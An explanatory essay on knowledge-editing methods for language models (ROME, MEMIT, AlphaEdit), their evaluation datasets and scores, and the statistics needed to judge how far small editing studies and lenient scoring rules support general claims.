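# What Knowledge-Editing Studies of Language Models Can and Cannot Show

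## What a knowledge edit is and what a study of one measures

Knowledge editing is a set of techniques for changing a trained language model's answers about a particular subject without retraining the model. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It stores what it learned in training in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. A knowledge edit changes some of those weights to try to replace one stored association with another. People edit models because facts go out of date, and retraining a large model to correct a single fact costs far too much. They also do it to study how models store facts. If a small change to chosen weights alters one fact and leaves the rest alone, that looks like evidence about where the model stores its facts and in what form.

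Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Danielle Darrieux, mother tongue, French) for the French actress. An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, for instance with English. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain how editing works. The new fact is deliberately false, so a model that answers "English" after the edit almost certainly did not get that answer from its training text. Researchers test for the fact by giving the model a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" and looking at what it predicts next.

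### Tokens, layers, keys and values

A model splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token starts as a vector (a list of numbers), which passes through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights used in much of the editing research, has 1,600 numbers in each vector and 48 layers. The vector after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. Each layer adds to the hidden state the output of attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of a feed-forward block (or MLP), which processes each token separately. Attention in these models uses only earlier tokens, so the hidden state at "Darrieux" can reflect "Danielle" but not the "is" that follows. The model uses the last token's final hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token.

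Most edits change the feed-forward block, which consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. The first matrix expands the hidden state into a longer vector (6,400 numbers in GPT-2 XL), and the second, W, shrinks it back to the original length. Editing researchers interpret this second step as a memory, in which the long input vector is a key k and the output vector is a value v = Wk. In this view, which goes back to work on linear associative memories in the 1970s, training has set W so that each key retrieves roughly the right value. Because every key is multiplied by the same matrix, W has no separate entry for Darrieux, and changing its numbers for one key can change the results for others.

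According to this hypothesis, when the model reaches the token "Darrieux", a feed-forward block in the middle layers turns the key for her name into a value that carries facts about her, and attention in later layers copies the relevant part to the end of the prompt. The main support comes from causal tracing, in which researchers corrupt the input and then restore internal states one at a time to see which ones bring back the original answer.

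### How ROME writes a new fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which most later methods build on. ROME belongs to the locate-then-edit family, whose methods choose a layer and a token position, then rewrite weights there. It rewrites the matrix W in a single layer (layer 18 in GPT-2 XL) and takes about two seconds on one graphics card.

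To find the key, ROME first runs a set of short texts through the model, each ending in "Danielle Darrieux", and records the vector that enters W at the last token of the name. It then averages these vectors to get the key k∗. The texts open with different random words so that the average does not depend on one context; without these words, the method's combined score dropped from 89.2 to 86.1. This step does not use the relation, so k∗ stands for Darrieux, and a question about her birthplace will produce nearly the same key as a question about her mother tongue.

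ROME next uses gradient descent to find the value, a vector v∗ that makes the model give a high probability to "English" on the chosen prompts when it replaces the block's output at "Darrieux". A second term in the search penalises any shift in how the model continues "Danielle Darrieux is a", to help preserve its description of her as an actress. This step does not change any weights. The search selects v∗ only by these effects on the model's output, and nothing else in the procedure ties it to the concept of a mother tongue.

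The last step writes the pair into the matrix:

W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, where L = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

v∗ − Wk∗ is the gap between the target value and the value the old matrix gives. C is the covariance of keys (without subtracting their mean), which Meng and colleagues estimate from 100,000 keys collected by running the model on Wikipedia text. The added matrix is called "rank-one" because it is one column multiplied by one row.

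The formula solves a least-squares problem with a constraint. Let K hold the old keys and V the old values, so that C = KKᵀ. ROME's derivation assumes that training left W with the smallest possible squared error on these pairs, which means WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. The edited matrix W′ is the one with the least squared error on the old pairs among all matrices that send k∗ exactly to v∗. Adding this constraint with a Lagrange multiplier L gives W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Lk∗ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from this one leaves (W′ − W)C = Lk∗ᵀ, which rearranges to the update. Substituting the update into W′k∗ = v∗ then determines L.

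A two-dimensional case shows the arithmetic. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that before the edit every key comes out as itself. Take k∗ = (1, 0) as the key for Darrieux and v∗ = (0, 1) as the value that yields "English". Then Wk∗ = (1, 0), the gap is (−1, 1), the denominator is 1, and L = (−1, 1). Multiplying L by the row (1, 0) and adding the result to W gives, row by row,

W′ = [[0, 0], [1, 1]]

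The edit works, since W′ sends (1, 0) to (0, 1). But it also unintentionally changes the output for a second key, (0.8, 0.6), which might belong to another French actress. That key came out as (0.8, 0.6) before the edit and now comes out as (0, 1.4). A key at right angles to k∗, such as (0, 1), still comes out as it went in.

The edit moves the output for any key k by L times the number (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk, which measures how much k overlaps with the edited key k∗. In the example the overlap is 0.8, so the output for the second key moves by 80% of the change intended for Darrieux. The factor C⁻¹ reduces the update's effect along directions that are common in ordinary text, which lowers the average damage. It cannot eliminate the damage for keys that resemble k∗, and similar people plausibly have similar keys.

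### What MEMIT and AlphaEdit change

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. ROME requires the new key to map exactly to its new value, while MEMIT minimises the summed squared error over old and new pairs. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights). Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, showed that both methods trade off the same two goals, preserving old keys and memorising new ones. When they confined MEMIT to one layer and made single edits in GPT-2 XL, its scores came within about a tenth of a point of ROME's on the three main measures.

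*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) restricts the update more strictly. It takes a large sample of keys for knowledge it should preserve, finds the directions in which those keys have practically no extent (their null space), and projects the update onto those directions. The sampled keys should then produce the same outputs as before. In the two-dimensional example, suppose (0.8, 0.6) is the key to protect. The update can then use only the direction at right angles to that key. Leaving aside a regularisation term, the update that still sends k∗ to v∗ gives W′ = [[0, 4/3], [1, −1/3]]. The output for the protected key stays the same, but (0, 1), which ROME's update left unchanged, moves to (4/3, −1/3).

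Real keys have thousands of dimensions, so there is far more room than this. But the guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and only approximately, because the method treats eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero. Fang and colleagues report that after 2,000 edits to LLaMA3, the share of neighbouring facts on which the model favours the right answer fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. That is a large drop, though the result is much better than MEMIT's 51.6% in the same test.

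### Datasets and scores

Most papers in the field report the same few measures, and most compute them on one or both of two datasets, CounterFact and zsRE.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact for the ROME paper. It holds 21,919 records, an average of 645 for each relation. Each record specifies one edit that replaces a true fact with a false one, such as moving the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It also includes two paraphrases of the edit prompt and ten "neighbourhood" prompts about other subjects that share the old object, in this case other organisations based in Ankara. For Darrieux, the neighbours would be other people whose mother tongue is French. Meng and colleagues chose such neighbours because they probably have similar keys, and the algebra predicts unwanted changes for subjects with similar keys.

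The other dataset, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), began as a question-answering task. Each record contains a true fact, such as that the Panzer 58 tank was commissioned in 1958, with one rephrased question and one unrelated one. The unrelated question in the Panzer record is about when the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike, ended.

*Efficacy* is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the edit prompt itself, though studies score this differently. On CounterFact, the new object usually has to be more probable than the old one, so changing "French" to "English" counts as a success if "English" has a probability of 2% and "French" 1%, even if a third word has 60%. On zsRE, the new answer must be the model's top prediction. Some researchers let the model write out its answer, while others use teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer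 as it predicts each next one.

*Edit generalisation* is whether one edit carries over to paraphrases of the edited fact and to questions that depend on it. The standard score tests only the paraphrases, by applying the efficacy rule to prompts like "Danielle Darrieux's native language is". Papers generally call this score "generalization" without qualification, so readers may think it covers more than two rewordings.

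*Specificity*, which some papers call locality, is whether answers that the edit should not change stay the same. CounterFact tests whether the model still gives the old object a higher probability than the new one for the neighbours. zsRE measures accuracy on the unrelated question.

Meng and colleagues' results for GPT-2 XL show how much the findings depend on the measure and dataset. All figures are percentages. "Fine-tuning" here means ordinary training on the new fact at a single layer, and the limited variant caps how much each weight can change.

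| | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact paraphrases | CounterFact neighbours | zsRE efficacy | zsRE paraphrases | zsRE specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 22.2 | 21.3 | 24.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 99.6 | 82.1 | 23.2 |
| Limited fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 92.3 | 47.2 | 23.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 99.8 | 88.1 | 24.2 |

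The three methods have nearly the same efficacy on CounterFact but differ in how much they damage neighbouring answers. Fine-tuning reaches 100% efficacy but ruins almost half of the neighbouring answers that the unedited model had right. On zsRE, it loses only one point of specificity, because specificity there is tested with random questions, such as one about an Australian strike, which are very unlikely to have a key near the edited one. Meng and colleagues say that zsRE's specificity score is not a sensitive measure of damage, so unharmed specificity on zsRE alone is weak evidence that an edit left other facts intact.

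The first row shows that an unedited model already passes the CounterFact efficacy test on 22% of records, because it sometimes gives the false object a higher probability than the true one. It also fails 22% of the neighbour tests, so ROME's neighbour score of 75.4 should be compared with the unedited model's 78.1 rather than with 100. These percentages also don't measure how strongly the edited model prefers the new object. ROME's efficacy and paraphrase scores differ by less than four points, but the new object's average lead over the old is 97.9 percentage points on the edit prompt and 62.7 on the paraphrases.

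Many papers also score the edited model's free text for fluency and consistency. Fluency falls when the model starts to repeat itself. Consistency compares the model's writing about the subject with reference texts about things that really have the new property. The consistency score is currently in doubt. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) closely matched AlphaEdit's efficacy, paraphrase and specificity scores, but on LLaMA3 they obtained a consistency of 3.4, compared with 32.4 in the original paper, and could not find the cause in the released code.

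### Three claims that one edit can seem to support

Suppose a researcher edits a model's stored fact about Darrieux's mother tongue, and the model now completes the prompt with "English". The weakest claim the researcher can make is that the output changed. Efficacy measures this directly, so for the tested prompts the main thing left to dispute is the scoring rule.

A larger claim is that the change carries over to other questions. Paraphrases are the closest of these. Questions whose answers should follow from the edit, such as which language Darrieux spoke as a small child, are more distant, as are questions that run in reverse, from the language to the person. Some evidence is encouraging. After ROME moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL placed Loch Lomond near the island, although no one had edited anything about lakes. But that is one example from a small selection, and the same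 paper reports that ROME's edits work in only one direction. A statement that starts from the Space Needle and ends at Seattle needs a separate edit from one that starts from Seattle and ends at the Space Needle.

The largest claim is that the edit overwrote the stored knowledge, so that the model no longer holds "French" as Darrieux's mother tongue anywhere. None of the standard scores tests this. ROME's update guarantees that one key retrieves one new value in one layer, but it does not constrain what the other 47 layers of GPT-2 XL contribute. A model could score equally well whether the new association replaced the old one or the old one is still in place and the new vector outweighs it. Meng and colleagues read ROME's success as confirming that middle-layer feed-forward blocks store facts. But they also conjecture that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. If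 so, a successful edit at layer 18 shows that the layer can hold the fact, but not that it held "French" before the edit.

Liu and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with nine methods, then ended the prompts in "is not" instead of "is". On records from CounterFact, the edited models still produced the new object in 67% to 77% of cases. A model that completes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English" has changed its output, but it is hard to say that it has learned that her mother tongue is English. Some of the failure may come from a weakness with negation that the model had before the edit, which is a reason for caution about Liu and colleagues' explanation that edits exploit shortcuts. But that weakness would not justify inferring new knowledge from a high efficacy score.

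Each of the three claims can be true of the edits in a study and false of others. Edit generalisation is whether a single edit carries over from one prompt to another, such as whether changing Darrieux's mother tongue on one prompt also changes it on the next. Transfer of a finding is whether a result obtained on a study's subjects, relations and models holds for untested ones. The literature uses "generalise" for both, but a high score on the first does not ensure the second. AlphaEdit's edits to LLaMA3 carried over to 94% of paraphrases, and Suresh and Hariharan got 93% when they repeated the experiment. But the method's advantage became uneven when they tried newer model families, and its performance degraded after about 5,000 edits.

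## What can be inferred from a small number of edits

An edit takes seconds, but testing the edited model and tracing what changed inside it can take far longer, so researchers often use a small sample. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) used 120 edits per dataset to limit computation. Whether a small sample is enough depends on the claim. A single edit can show that something is possible, but even several hundred may be too few to show that some kind of failure never happens.

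### What a single edit can settle

Suppose a researcher changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, and the model then also answers "English" when asked which language she spoke as a small child. This one case proves that an edit to this model can carry over to a related question. Because the claim is only that such a case exists, it needs no further examples, and it doesn't matter how the researcher found this one. Likewise, one failure is enough to refute the claim that edits always carry over.

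One success shows that an edit can carry over to related facts, but not that edits usually do. Meng and colleagues found that after an edit relocated Liberty Island, GPT-2 XL placed Loch Lomond near it. Such an effect could follow 5% of edits or 95%, and the example is consistent with either. Similarly, one failure does not show that edits cannot carry over.

A single successful edit can mislead if the model would have passed the test without it. GPT-2 XL passes the CounterFact efficacy test on 22% of records before any editing, so a search through 120 records would find about 27 apparent successes even if no edits had been made. A researcher with one example should therefore give the unedited model the same prompt, then repeat the edit with different random context words to see whether the result holds.

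### How precisely a sample fixes a success rate

The claim that ROME's edits succeed 90% of the time is about a population of possible edits, nearly all of which have never been made. To support it, a researcher needs a random sample from that population, and the sample's size limits how precise the claim can be.

Ten successes in ten edits are compatible with a method that fails three times in ten. If the true success rate is p and the edits are independent, the probability of ten successes is p¹⁰. A 95% confidence interval excludes the true rates that would make the observed result too improbable, and it usually allows 2.5% for error at each end. Solving p¹⁰ = 0.025 gives a lower limit of p = 0.69.

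*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting a standard error beside every score. When each answer is either right or wrong, the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of questions. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of p̂. This method relies on the central limit theorem, which needs a large n. With ten successes in ten, the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval contains only 100%.

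Wilson's interval behaves better in small samples. It contains every true rate p that satisfies

(p̂ − p)² ≤ 1.96² × p(1 − p)/n

The standard error on the right uses the candidate rate p instead of the observed rate. For ten successes in ten edits, the interval starts at 72%, close to the exact lower bound of 69%. For 108 successes in 120 edits (90%), it runs from 83% to 94%. Two research groups that each tested the same method on 120 edits could easily report 87% and 93% without either making a mistake.

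Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a larger imagined set, and the interval describes that larger set. A researcher who edited every CounterFact record would know the success rate on CounterFact exactly, but would still need an interval to estimate the rate for other facts. The interval also cannot correct for a nonrandom sample. Cao and colleagues used the first 120 of 1,031 CounterFact records. That may be as good as a random draw if the file's order is arbitrary, but shuffling the file first would remove the doubt.

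### Failures that never appeared

Claims of absence, such as "these edits do not damage the model", need the largest samples. If a failure occurs in a fraction f of all edits, the chance that n independent edits show none is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for f gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A study with no failures in 120 edits therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of up to about 2.5%. This bound is one-sided because only the upper end matters here; the two-sided convention used above for ten edits would give 3.0%.

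A sample of 120 edits will often miss rare failures. If a failure occurs in 0.5% of edits, there is about a 55% chance that none of the 120 will show it, because 0.995¹²⁰ ≈ 0.55. A researcher would need 598 edits for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Some failures, such as edits that disable a model altogether, are worth looking for even when they are this rare.

| Independent edits | 95% interval if 90% succeed | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures (one-sided 95%) | Chance of missing a failure that strikes 0.5% of edits |
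|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% to 98% | 26% | 95% |
| 50 | 79% to 96% | 5.8% | 78% |
| 120 | 83% to 94% | 2.5% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The figures in the last two columns are valid only if the test would detect the failure when it happened. A large sample cannot make up for an insensitive test such as zsRE's specificity questions.

### Why a hundred prompts can be worth ten

These calculations treat every observation as independent. But researchers often count each prompt as an observation, and prompts about the same edit tend to succeed or fail together. A CounterFact record has ten neighbourhood prompts, so 120 edits produce 1,200 neighbourhood answers. The ten answers for one record all come from the same altered weights, so if that edit did unusual damage, several of them will probably be wrong.

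The intraclass correlation ρ measures this dependence. It is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between subjects, as opposed to differences between prompts about one subject. Suppose each subject has m prompts, every score has variance σ², and any two scores for the same subject have correlation ρ. The variance of the subject's average is then the sum of m variances σ² and m(m − 1) covariances ρσ², divided by m². This comes to

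(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent prompts would give σ²/m. The factor in square brackets, the design effect, is how much the dependence inflates the variance.

With 5 subjects, 20 prompts each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 100 prompts carry about as much information as 9.5 independent ones. If 90% of the answers are right, the usual formula gives a standard error of 3 percentage points, but the real one is nearly 10. Writing more prompts for the same subjects barely helps, because the effective sample size for five subjects can never exceed 5/ρ, or 10 here. Spreading the same 100 prompts over 100 subjects would raise it to 100.

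Researchers do not have to guess ρ. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences that estimates the dependence from the scores themselves. The formula takes each pair of answers from the same cluster, multiplies their deviations from the overall average, and adds these products to the ordinary variance:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

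The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different answers i and j within a cluster. When answers in a cluster are right or wrong together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models on three standard tests. On DROP, which has many reading questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34, about three times the naive figure. On MGSM, which has the same maths problems in ten languages, it rose by a factor of 1.88. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10%. Miller concludes that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models probably gave confidence intervals for reading comprehension that are too narrow.

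The MGSM result corresponds to an intraclass correlation of about 0.28. If the answers to CounterFact's ten neighbourhood prompts per edit were equally correlated, the 1,200 answers from 120 edits would carry about as much information as 340 independent ones. That assumption should be checked before anyone relies on it.

Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters, as with five subjects. It is safer to average the scores for each subject and compute the interval from those five averages, using a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96.

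Averaging several randomly sampled answers to each question has a similar limitation. It reduces the noise in each question's score but not the variation between questions. In one of Miller's examples, where difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, averaging two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the overall score by a third. Four answers cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two-thirds. CounterFact's efficacy score involves no random sampling, so scoring the same edited model again adds no information.

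Mass editing makes the results for individual facts even more dependent on one another. When a researcher uses MEMIT to write 2,000 facts into a model, all 2,000 share one set of altered weights. The run yields plenty of data about individual facts in that model, but only one observation of how 2,000 edits affect a model. To learn how much that effect varies, the researcher has to repeat the run with other batches of facts.

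### Subjects, relations and templates as samples

Psychologists faced the same problem in experiments on language, which typically had a few dozen people respond to a few dozen words. They used statistics to check whether their results would hold for new people, but treated the tested words as if the language contained no others. In 1973, Herbert Clark named this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". A fixed effect is a factor whose tested values are the only ones of interest. Clark argued that to draw conclusions about verbs in general, researchers have to treat the tested verbs as a random effect, meaning a sample from a larger set.

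In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson used simulations to measure the false positive rates of the two usual tests, one of which accounts only for the sampling of people and the other only for the sampling of words. In extreme cases, these rates were ten or more times what was intended. A combined statistic called min F′ remedies this, but it becomes very conservative, and so misses real effects, when the words differ little from one another.

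Suppose a researcher compares edits to five people with edits to five cities, using 20 prompts for each subject and ρ = 0.5, and that both kinds of edit work equally well. The five people will still differ from the five cities by chance. The ordinary test treats the 100 prompts in each group as independent, so it finds a "significant" difference in more than half of such studies instead of the intended 5%. Adding prompts per subject makes this worse, because the test becomes more sensitive to chance differences between the same ten subjects.

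*The generalizability crisis* (Yarkoni, 2020) extends Clark's argument about words to other parts of a study. A verbal hypothesis and its statistical test should refer to roughly the same set of possible observations. Yet psychologists often model only the participants as a sample, even when they also mean to generalise over stimuli, tasks and research sites. Their published claim is then much broader than the one they tested.

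In an editing study, subjects, relations and prompt templates can all be random effects. A simple model of a score is

score = μ + S + R + T + e

where μ is the overall average, S, R and T are deviations due to the subject, the relation and the template, and e is what remains. If the study varies these factors separately, the variance of its average is

σ²(S)/n(S) + σ²(R)/n(R) + σ²(T)/n(T) + σ²(e)/n

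where n(S), n(R) and n(T) are the numbers of subjects, relations and templates. More subjects shrink only the first and last terms. For illustration, suppose scores vary by 20 percentage points between subjects and 10 between relations (as standard deviations), and ignore templates and the remaining noise. A study of 120 subjects spread over 3 relations has a standard error of about 6 points, nearly all of it due to the relations. Spreading the same 120 subjects over 30 relations cuts it to 2.6.

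A study that edits only facts about mother tongues can't show how much results differ between relations. Its result may still hold for birthplaces, but the data provide no evidence that it does. Even CounterFact covers only about 34 relations.

*There is no generalizability crisis* (2022) disputes Yarkoni's diagnosis, arguing that psychology has established ways to evaluate generality, by trying to falsify or confirm a theory. It also argues that Yarkoni's alternative cannot work, because no one can define the full set of ways to measure a hypothetical concept and because such a concept is more than its measurements.

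For knowledge edits, this objection is strongest against treating templates as a random sample. Nobody can list every question that would test whether a model treats English as Darrieux's mother tongue, so nobody can sample them at random. A researcher who wants to falsify the claim that edits carry over to rewordings doesn't need a random sample and can look for rewordings where they fail. But a report that edits carry over to 94% of paraphrases gives a rate, and if the templates have no definable population, that rate describes only the templates in the study. Subjects and relations are easier to defend as samples because a dataset supplies a list to draw them from.

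### Comparing two editors on the same facts

Testing two editing methods on the same facts can remove much of the noise from a comparison between them. Some facts are hard to edit by any method, so if each method is tested on a different sample, one may look worse only because its sample contained more of them. Schuurman (2011), in seminar slides on the dispute that followed Clark's paper, presents a related reply by Raaijmakers and colleagues, who argued that matching or counterbalancing items across conditions greatly reduces the bias Clark described. Using the same facts for both methods matches the items about as closely as possible.

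Suppose editors A and B each attempt the same 120 edits. Both succeed on 96 and both fail on 9. Only A succeeds on 12, and only B on 3. A's success rate is then 90% and B's is 82.5%, a difference of 7.5 points. An analysis that treats the two sets of scores as separate samples gives an interval from −1.2 to 16.2 points, which includes zero. Working from the difference on each fact instead gives 1.3 to 13.7. The reason is in the formula for the variance of a difference,

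Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where the covariance is positive if the editors tend to fail on the same facts.

Only the 15 facts on which the editors disagree provide evidence about which is better. If the editors were equally good, each of these facts would be equally likely to favour either one, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would be 3.5%.

Researchers can also calculate in advance how large a difference they are likely to detect. Miller's example assumes fairly typical variation in scores and a correlation of 0.5 between two models' scores. Detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time, with a 5% false-positive rate, then takes 969 independent questions. Under the same assumptions, 120 edits are enough to detect only differences of about 8.5 points or more. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a calculator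 for this. Its documentation cites Card and colleagues' 2020 finding that standard-sized language-processing test sets are too small for many of the effects that papers report as significant.

A small study that finds no significant difference between two editors therefore shows very little. To claim that they perform about equally well, a researcher needs an interval narrow enough to rule out any difference that would matter, and an interval from −7 to 9 points is too wide.

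### Choosing settings and examples after seeing the scores

Pairing does not protect against choices based on the test results. An editor has many settings, including which layer it rewrites and how strongly it protects old keys. If a researcher tries several and reports the best score, that score is partly luck.

If ten settings all have a true success rate of 80% and each is tested on 120 edits, each observed rate has a standard error of 3.7 points. If the ten scores are independent, the highest will be about 5.5 points too high on average. In practice, the scores are correlated because the same edits will be hard under every setting. With a correlation of 0.5, the highest score will still be about 4 points too high on average. With 1,000 edits, it would be less than 2 points too high, so this bias mainly affects small studies.

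The standard solution is to choose the settings on one group of edits and report scores on another. The groups should be divided by subject, because if both contained paraphrases about Darrieux, settings that happen to work for her would raise the final score. Researchers who want to make claims about new relations may also want to divide the groups by relation. The best settings can differ widely between datasets. For GPT-2 XL, Cao and colleagues report a best range of layers 15 to 40 on CounterFact and 31 to 47 on a dataset about well-known entities. When methods are compared, an editor tuned on the test facts has an unfair advantage over one run on its default settings.

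Testing many methods at once also makes it more likely that one will appear better than another by luck. Liu and colleagues compared nine methods, which makes 36 possible pairs. If all nine were equally good, tests at the 5% level would still produce nearly two significant differences on average. *evalci* offers two corrections and applies either one to every pair, so that a user cannot correct only for the pairs they want to report. Holm's procedure requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/36, or 0.0014, the next below 0.05/35, and so on. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the expected share of false findings among the differences it accepts.

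The choice of example subjects deserves as much suspicion as the choice of layer. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets*, a paper on experiments in spoken-word recognition, relates the choice of test items to a wider worry in psychology that researchers make so many decisions during a study that, by using this freedom opportunistically, they can make even impossible effects look statistically significant. In an editing paper, five impressive examples selected from 120 attempts are compatible with a success rate of only 4%. A reader would learn much more from five examples drawn at random, which would take the researcher no extra work.

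### When a small sample is the right choice

A few edits can be enough when the claim concerns only those edits. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes research that describes an individual case from research that looks for general laws. A researcher who wants to know how one edit changed the processing of Darrieux's name in one copy of GPT-2 XL doesn't need to study other edits. For that purpose, 500 prompts about her are a large sample, because the claim is about Darrieux and the prompts are the sampling unit. If the same researcher makes a claim about "how edits work", the study also has to sample subjects, and usually models.

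Small samples are also suitable for finding counterexamples. If a paper claims that an editing method leaves neighbouring facts intact, a critic should test the ones most likely to break, such as facts about subjects whose keys resemble the edited subject's. Choosing cases this way would bias an estimate of the failure rate, but a failure found this way still refutes the claim, provided that the unedited model gets the fact right and the failure is repeatable.

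Pilot studies also need few edits. Ten or twenty will often reveal a broken scoring rule, or prompts that the unedited model already fails. A somewhat larger pilot can provide the rough variance estimates that Miller's formula needs. Miller advises drawing whole clusters when subsampling questions for this purpose, which in an editing study means keeping all the prompts for each chosen edit. Researchers should not plan around the pilot's success rate as the expected result, because that rate is very uncertain with so few edits.

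## Tests of the edited fact itself

A larger sample makes a success rate more precise, but the rate still depends on what counts as a success. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, used AlphaEdit to write 1,000 facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion weights. The same edits scored 96% with teacher forcing but 78% when the model had to write out its answers unaided.

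### Five scoring rules

CounterFact's rule is the most lenient in common use, because the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. Liu and colleagues scored the same edits by this rule and by a stricter one, which requires the model to produce the new answer. On Wiki-Counterfact, another dataset of false facts, 92.4% of AlphaEdit's edits passed the lenient rule, but only 65.4% passed the stricter one.

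Exact match with teacher forcing requires each token of the new answer to be the model's top prediction. Suppose an edit should make a model name Horacio Coppola as Grete Stern's husband, and the name splits into four tokens: "Hor", "acio", "Copp" and "ola". The scorer gives the model the question and checks whether its top prediction is "Hor". It then adds "Hor" to the input, whether or not the model predicted it, and checks for "acio", and so on. A model that would have answered "Man Ray" fails on the first token. But once it has "Hor", the rest of the name is much easier to guess, so it may get the other three tokens right and score 75%.

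Teacher forcing inflates the score only because of this partial credit. If the scorer required all four tokens to be correct, a model that passed would also generate them without teacher forcing, as long as it always chose its top prediction.

In free generation, each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so an early mistake can lead to more mistakes later. Researchers have to decide where the answer ends and how closely it must match the target answer. Some require an exact match, while others accept any text that contains the target.

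A judging model is a second language model that reads the question, the intended answer and the edited model's reply, and marks the reply correct or incorrect. It can accept replies that use different wording or word order, which exact matching would reject.

In a forced choice, the edited model sees the old and new answers and has to pick one. Gu and colleagues applied this rule and three of the others to AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit. They group the last two with methods that map an edit request directly to a weight change. All figures are percentages.

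| Scoring rule | Unedited model | AlphaEdit | RLEdit | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with teacher forcing | 45.7 | 96.2 | 93.6 | 89.9 |
| Exact match in free generation | 18.1 | 78.0 | 72.5 | 58.5 |
| Judging model | 34.0 | 84.4 | 58.9 | 56.6 |
| Multiple choice | 33.7 | 79.4 | 41.9 | 37.3 |

The scoring rules can be ranked by strictness only roughly, because the judge gave AlphaEdit a higher score than exact matching did but gave RLEdit a lower one. The gap between editors also depends on the rule. The best and worst editors are 6 points apart with teacher forcing and 42 points apart with multiple choice. Even the unedited model scores 46% with teacher forcing, so an edited model that scores 90% has gained only 44 points.

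### What realistic scoring did to earlier results

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, examined how much of the field's reported success depended on such scoring. They built a dataset, QAEdit, from 19,249 questions in three established question-answering tests. Each edit inserts the correct answer to a question. They scored an editor only on questions that the unedited model had answered wrongly, so the unedited model's score is zero by design.

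Six methods tested on Llama-2-7b-chat, with each edit applied to a fresh copy of the model, had an average success rate of 38.5%. Success rates ranged from 61.1% for a form of fine-tuning to 1.2% for GRACE, which stores its edits outside the model's weights. ROME scored 58.5%. Without GRACE, the average would be 45.9%.

Under the scoring that earlier editing papers used, the same edits averaged 96.8%, so QAEdit's questions cannot explain most of the drop. Results on the older datasets also fell under the new scoring, but unevenly. ROME still scored 83.6% on CounterFact, down from 99.6%.

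The two kinds of scoring differ in four ways, and Yang and colleagues varied all four in experiments on Llama-3-8b with 3,000 QAEdit questions. The table orders their results to show how the score falls as each artificial aid is removed. The first row uses the bare question, teacher forcing, answers cut to the length of the correct one, and partial credit for matching tokens. Each later row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

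| Change to the test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier scoring | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
| Instruction added before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| Model writes its own answer | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| Judge replaces partial credit | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| Answer runs until the model stops | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

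Adding the instruction "Please answer the question" and labels for the question and answer lowered GRACE's score by 59 points. (WISE, like GRACE, keeps its edits in a separate memory.) For the other four methods, the largest loss came from no longer cutting answers short. ROME lost 23 points from this change and 8 from removing teacher forcing.

The drop in score from each change depends on the order of the changes. Without the instruction, removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's score by less than 2 points, but letting the answer run on lowered it by 48. The instruction apparently helps the model stop.

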